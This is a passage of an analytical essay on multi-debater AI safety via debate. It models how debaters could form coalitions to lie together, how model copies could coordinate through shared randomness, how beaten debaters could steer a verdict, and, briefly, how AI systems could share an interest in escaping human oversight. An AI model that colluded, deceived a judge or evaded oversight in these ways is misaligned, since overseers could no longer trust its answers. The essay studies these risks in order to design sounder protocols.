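- In a k-resilient equilibrium, defined by Abraham and co-authors in 2006, no coalition of up to k players can make even one of its members better off. A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1.

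These tests can give different results in Odd One Out. When all three players toss fair coins, each expects 1/3. Alice and Bob could instead agree that she picks heads and he picks tails. Carol would then always match one of them, and Alice and Bob would expect 1/2 each. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement, so the fair-coin equilibrium is neither strong nor coalition-proof.

In the equilibrium where Alice and Carol pick heads, Bob wins by picking tails. This equilibrium isn't strong either, because Alice and Carol could both switch to tails and get 1/3 each instead of nothing. But it is coalition-proof, because their agreement would not hold. If Alice expected Carol to switch, Alice could take the whole prize by staying on heads, and Carol could do the same if she expected Alice to switch. None of the equilibria of Odd One Out is strong.

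If members of a coalition can compensate each other, a designer needs an equilibrium in which no coalition can raise its combined reward. A zero-sum game has one exactly when the players' security levels add up to the total. In such an equilibrium, Alice and Bob together cannot lower Carol's payoff, so she is already getting the worst payoff that her strategy allows, which is at most her security level. The same is true of each player, so the security levels must add up to the total. Conversely, if they do add up to the total, suppose each player uses a strategy that guarantees its own level. A coalition that deviates cannot push the others below their levels, so it cannot raise its combined reward.

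Resilience in Abraham's sense is harder to achieve, because one member of a coalition may give up some of its own reward to raise another's. Under the pairwise rule, with three honest debaters and q above 1/2, Alice can raise Bob's reward by switching to a lie, because he is then more likely to win his contest with her. Honesty is therefore not 2-resilient, even though the pair's total reward falls. This matters if Alice has a reason to help Bob, for instance because they are copies of the same model.

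### What coordination is worth

A coalition's strength depends partly on whether its members can randomise together. In the coin game, Alice and Bob win 1 from Carol if all three pick the same side. They can guarantee an expected win of 1/2 by basing both their picks on one shared toss, but only 1/4 by tossing separately. Relabelling Carol's sides gives an equivalent game, in which Alice and Bob win if they match each other and Carol picks the opposite side.

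Separate tosses secure no more than 1/4. Suppose Alice picks heads with probability x and Bob with probability y. They both pick heads with probability xy and both pick tails with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). The product of these two probabilities is x(1 − x) · y(1 − y), which is at most 1/16, so at least one of them is no more than 1/4, and Carol picks that side.

Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, uses this game to show that the minimax theorem can fail for a team. If Alice and Bob must commit to separate random strategies before Carol chooses, they can guarantee winning only a quarter of the time. If Carol must commit first, her best choice is a fair coin, and they can both pick heads and win half the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, the order of commitment doesn't change what each player can guarantee.

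Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, measured how much one team can gain by committing last against another team. With two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, the gain can be as large as 1 for teams of two, which is half the full range of payoffs. For teams of three it can be 1.5. The advantage disappears if the members of each team can randomise jointly, because each team then acts as a single player.

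Team members who must randomize independently can still agree on their strategies in advance. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies the independent strategies that give a team the highest guaranteed payoff against one adversary. These strategies always form part of a Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the result to games with infinitely many strategies. The adversary's equilibrium strategy protects it against any one team member changing strategy, but not against several changing together. In the coin game, when Carol chooses by flipping a fair coin, Alice cannot gain by changing her strategy alone, but she and Bob can double their winnings by both choosing heads.

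The value of shared randomness can grow quickly with the size of the team. In *Team–maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) studied games in which n − 1 players team up against the last and each player has m actions. They proved that shared randomness can multiply the payoff the team can guarantee by as much as m to the power n − 2, but no more. For example, if four players must all match a fifth player's choice between two sides, they succeed half the time with a shared coin toss but only one time in sixteen with separate tosses.

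These are worst cases. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) found that teams in randomly generated games lost very little from being unable to communicate. The paper also distinguishes agreements made before play from messages sent during it. In one example, the adversary moves first, and one team member's only role is to see the move. A team with two actions to choose between always wins if this spy can tell a partner what it saw, but wins only half the time if they can only agree on a plan beforehand. Blocking private messages during a debate would therefore remove some of a coalition's advantage, but not its shared randomness.

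Copies of one model are well placed to share a random signal without communicating, taking it either from the question or, as Farina suggests, from a common clock. Because they process the question in the same way, they could settle on the same rule for turning some detail of it into a choice. But if Carol is also a copy and sees the same question, she can work out what the others will do and avoid it, so the danger is greater when two copies debate against a different model.

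The team model assumes that all members receive the same payoff. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) shows that a predicted team equilibrium can be unstable when members' payoffs differ. Under the single-prize rule, debaters who give the same answer always receive the same reward, so the assumption holds for debaters who have agreed on a lie.

### When two debaters gain by lying together

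In the yes-or-no model with three debaters and the single-prize rule, each debater gets 1/3 if all are honest. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to give the wrong answer while Carol stays honest. If the judge backs Carol with probability q, Alice and Bob expect (1 − q)/2 each. They gain only if this is more than 1/3, which requires q to be below 1/3, so the judge must be wrong more than two thirds of the time in this situation.

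A lone liar has an easier task because it does not have to share the prize. Its expected payoff is 1 − q, which is more than 1/3 when q is below 2/3. More generally, k out of n debaters gain by switching from unanimous honesty to the same lie if q is below 1 − k/n, so larger coalitions need a less accurate judge. If the judge's accuracy does not depend on how many debaters are on each side, a single liar could therefore profitably deceive any judge that a coalition could.

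Coalitions become a separate problem when the judge is swayed by how many debaters take each side. Suppose the judge sides with the majority 80% of the time, whether or not the majority is right. The expected rewards are then as follows.

| Answers | Each honest debater | Each lying debater |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1/3 | – |
| Two honest, one lying | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| One honest, two lying | 0.2 | 0.4 |
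| All lying | – | 1/3 |

Unanimous honesty is a Nash equilibrium, because a lone liar's reward falls from 1/3 to 0.2. But two debaters who lie together each raise their reward to 0.4, and neither gains by returning to the truth. The remaining honest debater then does better by joining them, which raises its reward from 0.2 to 1/3. Unanimous lying is also a Nash equilibrium, though two debaters could gain by switching to the truth together. The judge's errors make the debate resemble the majority game, because a debater's reward depends more on being on the larger side than on being right.

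A test of single deviations only would miss coalitions. It would show that honesty is an equilibrium and that a lone liar usually loses. To check for coalitions, a developer would have to measure how often the judge backs the correct answer when one honest debater faces two who agree on the same lie.

Human judges in Carro and colleagues' one-on-one debates were 57.6% accurate. Taking that as a rough guide, a second liar would have to lower accuracy by more than 24 percentage points before a pair could gain, though those debates give no evidence about how strongly the number of debaters supporting an answer sways people. A judge could reduce the risk by grouping identical answers and assessing the best argument for each, without seeing how many debaters support it.

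### How repetition holds a coalition together

A coalition that would collapse in a single debate can survive if its members expect to meet again. The folk theorems show that, under mild conditions, players who can observe past behaviour and care enough about the future can sustain almost any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The threat of that lowest payoff deters players from deviating.

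Players gain nothing from forming a coalition in a two-player zero-sum game, because each can already secure the value of the game. With three players, a player's share in a coalition may be much larger than its worst payoff.

In a repeated majority game, suppose that Alice and Bob are partners and everyone follows the convention that a player who deserts a partner is left out from then on. Let each round count for δ times as much as the one before. If Carol offers Bob 3/4, he can stay with Alice and get 1/2 in every round, or accept and get 3/4 now and −1 in every later round. Staying is at least as good if

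1/2 ≥ (3/4)(1 − δ) − δ,

which holds whenever δ is at least 1/7. The most Carol could offer without being worse off in that round is 2, leaving her with −1. Even that would not tempt Bob if δ is at least 1/2. Alice and Carol are willing to carry out the punishment, because each gets 1/2 from their new partnership.

The threat works less well if Bob and Carol can make a lasting deal. Their combined reward is −1/2 in every round while Alice and Bob are partners. If Bob deserts, it rises to 1 for that round and then returns to −1/2. They come out ahead overall, so Carol could compensate Bob from her later winnings. Aumann proved that, in an infinitely repeated game, the payoffs that withstand deviations by coalitions coincide with one version of the core. The majority game's core is empty when rewards are freely divisible, so no partnership is safe from such deals, but the partnership survives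 if each pair must split evenly.

Shared randomness also makes threats more severe. In the coin game, it doubles the average loss that Alice and Bob can impose on Carol per round. A debater facing the larger loss has more reason to do what the others want.

A designer can weaken these arrangements by changing the debaters' partners, hiding their identities and rewarding each debate separately. A known final round can also help. In the example where Alice and Bob each overlook the other's errors at Carol's expense, both would expose errors in the last debate because neither could be punished for it later. Knowing this, they would have no reason to stay silent in the debate before it, and the same reasoning extends back to the first debate, provided they know from the start which one is last.

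### Whether more varied debaters prevent collusion

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can design groups of AI systems so that collusion among them is likely to fail. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay that reproduces the argument, lists the conditions that make collusion easier. They include few participants, similar histories and objectives, free communication, and repeated decisions that the other participants can observe. Collusion is also easier if the plan can survive a few defectors, and if everyone knows that all these conditions hold.

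The opposite conditions make collusion harder, and Drexler argues that they are mostly good engineering practice. Developers already have reasons to use several different systems to propose answers and different critics to check them, and a single critic can expose a deception that depends on everyone's silence. Developers can also limit communication between the systems and use fixed models that treat each question separately.

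A fixed total reward supports this argument in one respect. When all n debaters lie together, each gets 1/n, the same as if all were honest. The group cannot gain from the lie, so there is no extra reward to keep its members loyal. A debater that breaks ranks and tells the truth gains if the judge backs it more than 1/n of the time. That threshold is a third with three debaters and a tenth with ten.

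Adding debaters helps less if the judge is swayed by how many of them agree. Nine liars may then be so much more convincing than two that the judge almost never sides with the one debater who disagrees. In Drexler's terms, the outcome has become insensitive to defectors. Many coordinated debaters can also overwhelm a judge who has time to check only a few of their claims.

The argument is weaker still if the debaters share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts to determine a model's behaviour. Whatever leads one copy of a model to lie may lead all of them to, so ten copies are not ten independent obstacles to a conspiracy. If the copies always gave the same answer, each would receive a tenth of the prize whether they were honest or not, so the reward would not favour honesty. It would do so only in debates where random variation made the copies disagree.

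Using models with different weights doesn't fully solve this. Models trained on much the same text, or against the same judge, could learn similar habits and recognise the same signals without exchanging messages. Drexler himself lists shared histories among the conditions that help collusion. Treating each question separately during use also doesn't undo what the models learned over many debates in training.

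A designer who uses copies of one model removes most of the shared interests that arise when debaters disagree about the odds, but also makes it easier for two debaters to coordinate against the third. Using more varied models makes this coordination harder but allows more of those shared interests.

A broader objection is that debaters may share interests even when their reward is zero-sum. For example, two AI systems might both prefer to escape human oversight, even if chance then decided which of them benefited. No way of dividing the reward could remove that shared interest. Restricted communication and differences between the systems could still make it hard for them to act on it, but the fixed total reward would no longer set them against each other.

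## Kingmaking by players who cannot win

Members of a coalition act together because they gain by it, but a player with nothing to gain can also decide a contest between two others. This is kingmaking, in which a player chooses which of its rivals does well without making its own result worse. The third player in Odd One Out had this choice when the other two picked opposite sides.

### Three gladiators

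Three gladiators have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. On their turn, a gladiator must attack one of the others. The weaker fighter dies, and the stronger one loses as much strength as the weaker one had. The last gladiator alive wins.

The survivor of the first fight has a strength of at most 2, since 5 − 3 = 2, while 5 − 4 and 4 − 3 both equal 1. The gladiator who stayed out still has a strength of at least 3 and wins the second fight. The gladiator who moves first therefore always loses, but chooses which of the other two wins. For example, if the strongest moves first and attacks the weakest, the middle one wins. If the strongest attacks the middle one instead, the weakest wins.

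Kingmaking can't happen when two players split a fixed total reward. If two moves give Alice the same reward, they also give Bob the same reward, because his is the total minus hers. With three players, Alice's reward fixes only the sum of what Bob and Carol get, and her choice may still decide how they divide it.

If the players' combined score can vary, indifference matters even with two players. *Tie-breaking in self interest cumulative subtraction games* (2025) studies a game in which two players take pebbles from a heap and each tries to collect as many as possible. Some pebbles may be left over, so a player can be indifferent between two moves that leave its opponent with different amounts. The outcome can therefore depend on how players break ties, so the paper assumes a fixed rule for breaking them.

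Programs for games with several players need such a rule too. *Lecture 8* (Sturtevant, 2013) describes a standard search method that assumes each player cares only about its own payoff. The program replaces the best move found so far only when a later one is strictly better. When a kingmaker is to move, the winner therefore depends on the order in which the program lists the moves.

*Player preferences in N-player games* (Edixhoven and Kosters, 2018) assumes more about the players in order to simplify the game trees of three-player board games. It begins with selfish players, who take a certain win when they can and prefer any chance of winning to none. Selfishness alone gives no way to compare a win for one rival with a win for the other. The paper then adds a form of caution, under which a player avoids options that offer more ways to lose. Together, these assumptions are enough to reduce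 any position to a short standard form, as long as the same player always starts. But a player still can't rank two positions that differ only in which rival they favour.

### Three-player Kuhn poker

In three-player Kuhn poker, a player who is still competing has the same kingmaking power as the doomed gladiator who moves first, and has it in every hand. Kingmaking is therefore not limited to the end of a game.

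The deck has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Player 1 may check, which adds nothing to the pot, or bet one more chip. If player 1 checks, player 2 has the same choice, and then player 3. Once somebody bets, each of the others in turn must either call, by adding a chip, or fold. The highest card among the players who haven't folded wins the pot.

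Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a large family of Nash equilibria of this game. They ran a learning algorithm many times from different random starting points, looked for a pattern in its solutions, and then proved that the pattern gives equilibria. Player 1 always checks at first in these equilibria. Player 2 sometimes bluffs, betting with a 1 or a 2. Let β be the larger of the probabilities with which it bluffs with those two cards. Player 2 can set β anywhere from 0 to 1/4, and the expected payoffs per hand, in chips, are

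- player 1: −(1/2 + β)/24
- player 2: −1/48
- player 3: (1 + β)/24.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **β = 0** | −2/96 | −2/96 | 4/96 |
| **β = 1/4** | −3/96 | −2/96 | 5/96 |

Player 2 moves 1/96 of a chip per hand from player 1 to player 3 by bluffing as often as the family of equilibria allows. This raises player 1's loss by half and leaves player 2's own payoff unchanged. No player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

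With a 1 or a 2, player 2 is indifferent between checking and bluffing because both lose one chip on average. If it checks, it can expect to lose its one-chip ante. If it bluffs, somebody calls three times in four and it loses two chips. The rest of the time both rivals fold and it wins their two antes, so the average is −2 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4 = −1.

Player 2 can lose an extra 1/96 of a chip if it bluffs only with a 1 while player 3 follows a different equilibrium from the same family. It can avoid this risk by bluffing equally often with a 1 and a 2. But any shared rate from 0 to 1/4 is equally safe, so avoiding the risk doesn't determine how player 2's bluffing affects the other two players.

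Szafron and colleagues mention an earlier poker example designed to have this property. Kuhn poker has it without being designed to, so a reward rule could also have it by accident. They leave open whether Kuhn poker has other equilibria.

Billingham (2018), in *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found every equilibrium of a smaller version, in which a player holding the lowest card must check or fold. When the pot starts at three chips, as in the ordinary game, player 2 can again move up to 1/96 of a chip from player 1 to player 3. One player has a similar freedom when the pot starts at 3.5 or 5 chips.

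Those are isolated values, but a slight change to the prizes does not always remove the problem. In *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, Billingham (2018) studied a still smaller game, in which only the last player can open the betting, and found that player 1 can transfer profit from player 2 to player 3 at every starting pot above about 6.77. If the players take turns in each seat, two allies can use these transfers to favour each other without a binding agreement.

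### Why rivals attack the strongest player

A kingmaker is indifferent between its rivals, but players who can still win usually aren't. In three-player games, they often attack the strongest player out of self-interest. Either way, the best player may lose because of what the others do to it.

The clearest example is a three-way duel. The game theorist Kilgour worked out the equilibria of several versions, and Toral and Amengual rederived them in *Distribution of winners in truel games* by calculating the chances of each sequence of eliminations. In one version, a randomly chosen survivor picks a target and shoots, and this repeats until one player remains. Suppose Alice always hits, Bob hits 80% of the time and Carol 50%.

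| | Accuracy | Chance of winning if targets are random | Chance of winning in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 100% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| **Bob** | 80% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| **Carol** | 50% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

In equilibrium, each player aims at the more accurate rival because it would rather face the less accurate one in the final duel. Alice aims at Bob, while Bob and Carol both aim at Alice. Nobody aims at Carol, so she always reaches the final duel. Alice is eliminated first with probability (0.8 + 0.5)/2.3, or 56.5%, and Bob otherwise. In a duel, each player's chance of winning is proportional to its accuracy, so Carol beats Bob 38.5% of the time and Alice 33.3% of the time. Her overall chance of winning is 0.565 × 0.385 + 0.435 × 0.333, or about 36.2%.

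*Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* summarises earlier results as showing that the weakest shot has the best odds unless the players' accuracies differ dramatically. When three players are repeatedly drawn at random from a population with every level of accuracy, the best shots still win most often in the random-order version. But adding players hurts the best shot, because everyone else aims at that player.

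A weak player can also gain by holding back. *Quantum two and three person duels* describes a duel between three players, who hit their target one third of the time, two thirds of the time and every time. If they take turns in order of increasing accuracy and have unlimited bullets, the weakest survives about 40% of the time if it misses its first shot on purpose, but only 31% of the time if it aims at the most accurate player. By missing, it lets the other two fight and then gets the first shot at the survivor. A debater could similarly notice a flaw in a strong rival's answer and leave it for somebody else to raise.

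Shooting is a crude model of argument, because a debater that loses a point doesn't disappear. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral also studied a version in which three people with different opinions try to convert one another until all agree. Each does best by trying to convert the rival with the most persuasive opinion. When the same three accuracies are used as the chances of persuading, the most persuasive opinion prevails about 39% of the time, the middle one 38% and the least persuasive 23%. The most persuasive opinion keeps a slight lead because everyone it converts then spreads it, but it need not be the true one.

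Economists have found a similar pattern in competitions for promotion. *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) analyses workers who can either improve their own performance or damage a rival's. More able workers face more attacks, and the most able may not have the best chance of promotion.

Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, explains why this takes at least three contestants. To win, a contestant has to beat all its rivals. Suppose Carol would beat Alice 40% of the time and Bob 80% of the time, independently. Her chance of winning is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. If she damages Alice's work enough to raise the 40% to 50%, her chance of winning rises to 40%. If she instead damages Bob's work enough to raise the 80% to 90%, it rises only to 36%. Damaging Alice's work helps more because Carol will probably beat Bob anyway.

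In a simple case of Münster's model, this sabotage makes every contestant equally likely to win, regardless of ability. The most able contestants may then decline to enter. The result depends on each act of sabotage doing the same damage, however much the victim has already suffered. In Chen's model, each further attack on the same victim does less damage, and the contestant with the best expected performance does not always suffer the most.

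Criticism in a debate differs from sabotage because it can be correct. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, point out that exposing a rival politician's lies harms the rival but informs voters. If the strongest debater is a convincing liar, a designer wants the other debaters to concentrate on it. If it is honest, it has to answer two opponents who are both looking for whatever will turn the judge against it. This applies when the debaters give different answers, since those who give the same answer under the single-prize rule share a reward and have no reason to attack each other's case.

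### When a beaten debater decides the verdict

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol give three different answers to a question, and the player whose answer the judge picks gets the whole prize. Alice is right. The judge has already rejected Carol's answer, and Carol loses if she switches to another, as in the 2018 debate game. She has the last statement, but she gets nothing whatever she says. The judge will pick Alice's answer 90% of the time if Carol explains a real flaw in Bob's answer, but only 40% of the time if she raises a misleading objection to Alice's.

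If Carol helps Alice with probability x, the judge is right with probability 0.4 + 0.5x. Carol's reward doesn't depend on x, so every value of x is compatible with equilibrium, and the theory predicts only that the judge will be right between 40% and 90% of the time. In a two-player debate, a beaten debater can't decide who wins, because its only rival has already won.

Kingmaking is less of a danger in the yes-or-no model with the single-prize rule. If Alice is honest and Bob lies, Carol can join either side and share its prize. She expects q/2 for joining Alice and (1 − q)/2 for joining Bob, so she is indifferent only if q = 1/2. The danger is greater when a question has several possible answers, or when the rules stop debaters from changing positions.

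An indifferent debater may still tell the truth if earlier training has inclined it to. But the debate reward does nothing to maintain that inclination, and because the debater gets the same reward whether it lies or tells the truth, even a very weak motive is enough to decide which it does. Carol might help Bob because she expects him to help her in a later debate. She might also have learned to attack the leader in debates she could still win, and keep doing so when she can't. If honest debaters are usually ahead, that habit would often lead her to attack them.

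People don't always behave neutrally when they have nothing to gain. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Charness and co-authors in which participants earned a fixed wage but could see how they ranked. Some still spent resources to spoil others' work. This is weak evidence about AI systems, but it suggests caution about assuming that losing players will be harmless.

### Remedies and what they cost

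An obvious remedy is to give every debater, including those who cannot win, a small bonus ε when the judge is right. Carol then gains 0.5ε by helping Alice, so any positive bonus breaks the tie. But awarding the bonus requires knowing the right answer, and debate is meant for questions that people can't check. A designer could mix in test questions with known answers. If one question in twenty is a test and the debaters can't tell which, a bonus of 0.02 gives Carol an expected gain of only 0.0005 from helping Alice. Training might not pick up such a small difference, and almost any other motive would outweigh it.

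A larger bonus has its own drawback, because the total reward is no longer fixed. All three debaters gain whenever the designer's check marks the verdict as correct, so if the check is fallible, they share an interest in fooling it. The designer could keep the total fixed by taking the two losers' bonuses out of the winner's prize, but the winner would then receive slightly less for a true answer (1 − 2ε) than for a false one (1).

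Players can be rewarded by rank without anyone knowing the correct answer. If second place is worth something, the middle gladiator is no longer indifferent when it moves first, because it dies first if it attacks the strongest and comes second if it attacks the weakest. But the strongest gladiator comes second when it moves first, and the weakest comes third, whatever they do. A prize for second place therefore removes the kingmaking in only one of the three cases.

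Rank prizes also change whom the contestants attack. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) shows that extra prizes can turn sabotage away from strong contestants and towards weak ones, which helps the best contestant win. In a debate, Carol would attack whichever rival she had the better chance of overtaking. This helps the true answer win only if it already looks stronger. A second prize also makes winning matter less. With prizes of 0.7 and 0.3, the gap between first and second place is 0.4 instead of 1, so a debater fighting for first place has less than half as much to gain from being right. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that, in contests generally, a smaller gap between prizes reduces both sabotage and useful effort.

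Rewarding debaters by margin can be worse. Suppose the judge divides one point among the three answers, and each loser transfers to the winner a reward equal to the difference between their scores, so the rewards sum to zero. If Carol's score is stuck at zero, she loses the winner's entire score, which is 0.9 if the judge strongly favours Alice and 0.5 if the judge is torn between Alice and Bob. Carol therefore strictly prefers to leave the judge as undecided as possible. If the designer instead rewards each debater with its own score, she is indifferent again.

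Removing beaten debaters deals with the problem more directly. Once Carol has left, Alice and Bob are in an ordinary two-player zero-sum debate with its usual guarantees. But the judge must decide early who can't win, and may be wrong. The judge could easily remove an honest debater too soon if their case takes several turns to explain, especially if both rivals have been attacking it. The judge also loses a critic who might have exposed the remaining liar. Because a kingmaker needs only one statement, the rule must take effect before the beaten debater's last turn.

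A designer can also hide the standings, so that no debater knows it has lost. Carol would then have a reason to keep defending her own answer. Chowdhury and Gürtler write that restricting information is perhaps the most important policy against sabotage. They cite three-person experiments by Gürtler and co-authors in which leaders suffered more sabotage in the final round and hiding the interim results raised effort in the early rounds.

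Secrecy is harder to maintain in a debate, because the debaters can read the whole exchange and training rewards them for predicting the judge. When secrecy does work, debaters can't tell which of their points failed to convince the judge, so they don't know what to explain further. Having all the debaters submit their closing statements at the same time would conceal less, but would leave them unable to answer a misleading final objection.

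Hiding the standings would not help in a game like Kuhn poker. Player 2 already doesn't know who will win the hand, and might win it, but can still choose which rival does better on average without lowering its own average payoff.

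## A single prize for several debaters

A third debater can make the verdict less reliable even without coalitions, which require coordination, or kingmaking, which requires a debater with nothing left to win. Under the single-prize rule, debaters who give the same answer split the prize, so a debater that gives a different answer from the rest keeps the whole prize if it wins. A debater can therefore expect to win more by lying, even when the judge is usually right.

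### How accurate the judge must be

In the yes-or-no model, a lone liar expects 1 − q, against 1/n for staying honest with the rest. Unanimous honesty is therefore an equilibrium only if

q ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Unanimous lying is an equilibrium only if q is at most 1/n, since a lone truth-teller's expected payoff is q. With two debaters, the limits for truthful and lying equilibria are both 1/2, so there is always a stable unanimous answer. With three, the limits are 2/3 and 1/3, and with ten they are 9/10 and 1/10. When q lies between the limits, a debater can always gain by breaking away from a unanimous answer, whether true or false.

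Above the upper limit of 1 − 1/n, the single-prize rule works well because honesty is strictly dominant. The temptation to lie is greatest when all of a debater's n − 1 rivals are honest, and honesty is then better only if q exceeds 1 − 1/n. Every other case requires less accuracy. If all the rivals lie, honesty is better if q exceeds 1/n. If k rivals are honest, with at least one rival on each side, honesty earns an expected q/(k + 1) of the prize and lying earns (1 − q)/(n − k), so honesty is better if q exceeds (k + 1)/(n + 1). That threshold is at most (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is below 1 − 1/n.

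Rearranged, the condition limits the number of debaters to 1/(1 − q). Experiments with one debater on each side give rough values of q. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. The table lists this result with two from Carro and colleagues.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate | Most debaters for which honesty is stable |
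|---|---|---|
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 57.6% | 2 |
| People (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | 70.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | 90.4% | 10 |

In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues require a debate protocol in which, at equilibrium, no debater could earn more by answering dishonestly. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the protocol meets this requirement with two debaters but not with three.

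### Three debaters and a judge who is right 60% of the time

With three debaters and q = 0.6, a debater's expected reward depends on how many of its two rivals are honest.

| Honest rivals | Reward for honesty | Reward for lying | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.400 | −0.067 |

Each additional honest rival lowers the advantage of honesty by 1/6. A debater should therefore be honest if it expects fewer than 1.6 honest rivals on average, and lie if it expects more. At exactly 1.6, it is indifferent.

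In the symmetric equilibrium, every debater is honest with the same probability p. Each then has an average of 2p honest rivals, which must equal 1.6, so p is 0.8. All three are honest 51.2% of the time and all three lie 0.8% of the time. They disagree in the other 48% of debates, and the judge gets 60% of those right. The final answer is therefore correct with probability 0.512 + 0.48 × 0.6, or 80%.

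The game also has an asymmetric equilibrium in which two debaters always tell the truth and the third always lies. The liar's expected payoff is 0.4, more than the 1/3 it would get by joining the honest pair. Each honest debater's expected payoff is 0.3, more than the 0.2 it would get by joining the liar. Because the debaters always disagree, the final answer is correct only 60% of the time. In the only other kind of equilibrium, one debater is always honest and the other two are each honest 60% of the time, so the final answer is correct 74.4% of the time.

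With two debaters and the same judge, honesty is the dominant strategy, so the final answer is always correct. Adding a third debater that also knows the truth makes the answer wrong in 20% to 40% of debates. If q is 57.6%, as it was for the people in Carro and colleagues' study, the symmetric equilibrium gives a correct answer 72.8% of the time.

The general symmetric equilibrium has a convenient property. The chance that the final answer is correct equals the average amount of prize money that honest answers win. Every debater expects 1/n whether it tells the truth or lies, and it tells the truth with probability p, so honest answers win n × p × 1/n = p on average. The final answer is therefore correct with probability p, which satisfies

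p = pⁿ + q[1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ].

For q = 0.6, this gives 80% with three debaters, 68% with four, 64% with five and about 60% with ten. As the number of debaters grows, the proportion who are honest approaches the judge's accuracy. At that point the debaters' choice of answers does nothing to correct the judge's errors.

These results assume that the debaters care only about their expected reward, that the judge accepts a unanimous answer, and that q is the same regardless of how many debaters are on each side.

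Letting the debaters answer in turn doesn't help. The last debater will lie if the first two were honest and otherwise tell the truth. If the first debater is honest, the second gains by lying, because the last will then be honest and the second will be the only liar. The first debater can anticipate this and lie first. Its expected payoff is then 0.4, the other two do best by telling the truth, and the final answer is again correct 60% of the time.

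### Whether more honest debaters make the judge more accurate

The assumption that q stays the same is easier to challenge. Two honest debaters might explain the truth better than one, and nine might overwhelm a lone liar. Unanimous honesty requires the judge's error rate to be at most 1/n when n − 1 honest debaters face one liar. Doubling the number of debaters therefore halves the allowed error rate.

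If honest debaters work independently, the judge's error rate can easily be kept low enough. Suppose each one fails to expose the lie 40% of the time, and the judge errs only if they all fail. The error rate is then 16% with two honest debaters and 6.4% with three, well below the required 33% and 25%. Under these conditions, adding debaters makes lying less attractive.

Honest debaters cannot correct some errors, perhaps because the judge cannot follow the relevant argument. Suppose these errors occur in 30% of debates. In the other 70%, each honest debater independently misses the right rebuttal one time in seven, so the judge's error rate with one honest debater is 40%. A second honest debater reduces it to about 31.4%, just below the 1/3 needed to deter a lone liar among three debaters. A third reduces it to nearly 30%, but with four debaters it would have to be below 25%. With n debaters,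 the irreducible error rate must be below 1/n, so here the limit is three debaters.

The evidence suggests that adding participants often soon stops helping. Elasky and colleagues found that one independent critique provided most of the benefit of debate, and that removing later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to the judge. Their debates had only one critic, so they don't show what a second would have added.

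Adding agents may also reduce how much each one contributes. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) argues that language models in collaborative groups show a form of social loafing, people's tendency to work less hard in larger teams. In its model, independent reasoning declines under peer pressure, and the decline depends partly on how closely related the systems are. Those agents collaborate, whereas debaters compete. Honest debaters who share a prize fall between these cases, since each benefits from the others' work.

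A designer could instead add judges. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 68.3% of the time, enough for three debaters. Systematic errors that the judges share would remove this gain. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and co-authors showing that such errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that more diverse juries may reduce this risk.

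### Candidates and forecasters

Economists and political scientists have long studied a similar problem in elections. In Hotelling's model of spatial competition, voters are spread along a line, each candidate picks a position, and everyone votes for the nearest candidate. A debate over a numerical answer works the same way if the judge forms an estimate and picks the closest answer. If a debater doesn't know what the estimate will be, its chance of winning corresponds to a candidate's share of the vote.

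Two candidates settle next to each other at the median, with half the voters on either side. Two debaters would do the same, so their answers would be true if the judge's median estimate is correct. With three candidates, no set of fixed positions is ever an equilibrium. Bhaskar and Pyne (2024) show in *Nearly Tight Bounds on Approximate Equilibria in Spatial Competition on the Line* that wherever three candidates stand and however the voters are spread, at least one candidate can gain a twelfth of all the votes by moving.

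To see why, suppose that no candidate can gain more than ε.

- The middle candidate gets at most ε from each side, because otherwise an outer candidate could move in next to it and take those votes. It therefore has at most 2ε in total.
- If the middle candidate moved, it could get no more than 3ε anywhere else.
- It could move just outside or just inside either of the outer candidates. The votes available at these four positions add up to all the votes, so 12ε must be at least 1.

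For the least favourable distribution of voters, the possible gain is a sixth of the votes. With m candidates, the candidates can always be positioned so that none can gain more than 1/(m + 1) of the votes. This limit falls as m grows, which Bhaskar and Pyne describe as increasing stability. But the average candidate receives 1/m of the votes, and for some distributions some candidate can always gain at least 1/(m + 3), wherever the candidates stand. In a large field, a candidate may therefore be able to gain nearly as many votes as the average candidate receives.

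The yes-or-no model is more stable, since it has equilibria in which each debater gives a fixed answer. It has only two positions, so a debater cannot keep moving slightly closer to a rival. In both models, however, if three competitors take the position that two would share, one of them can gain by leaving it.

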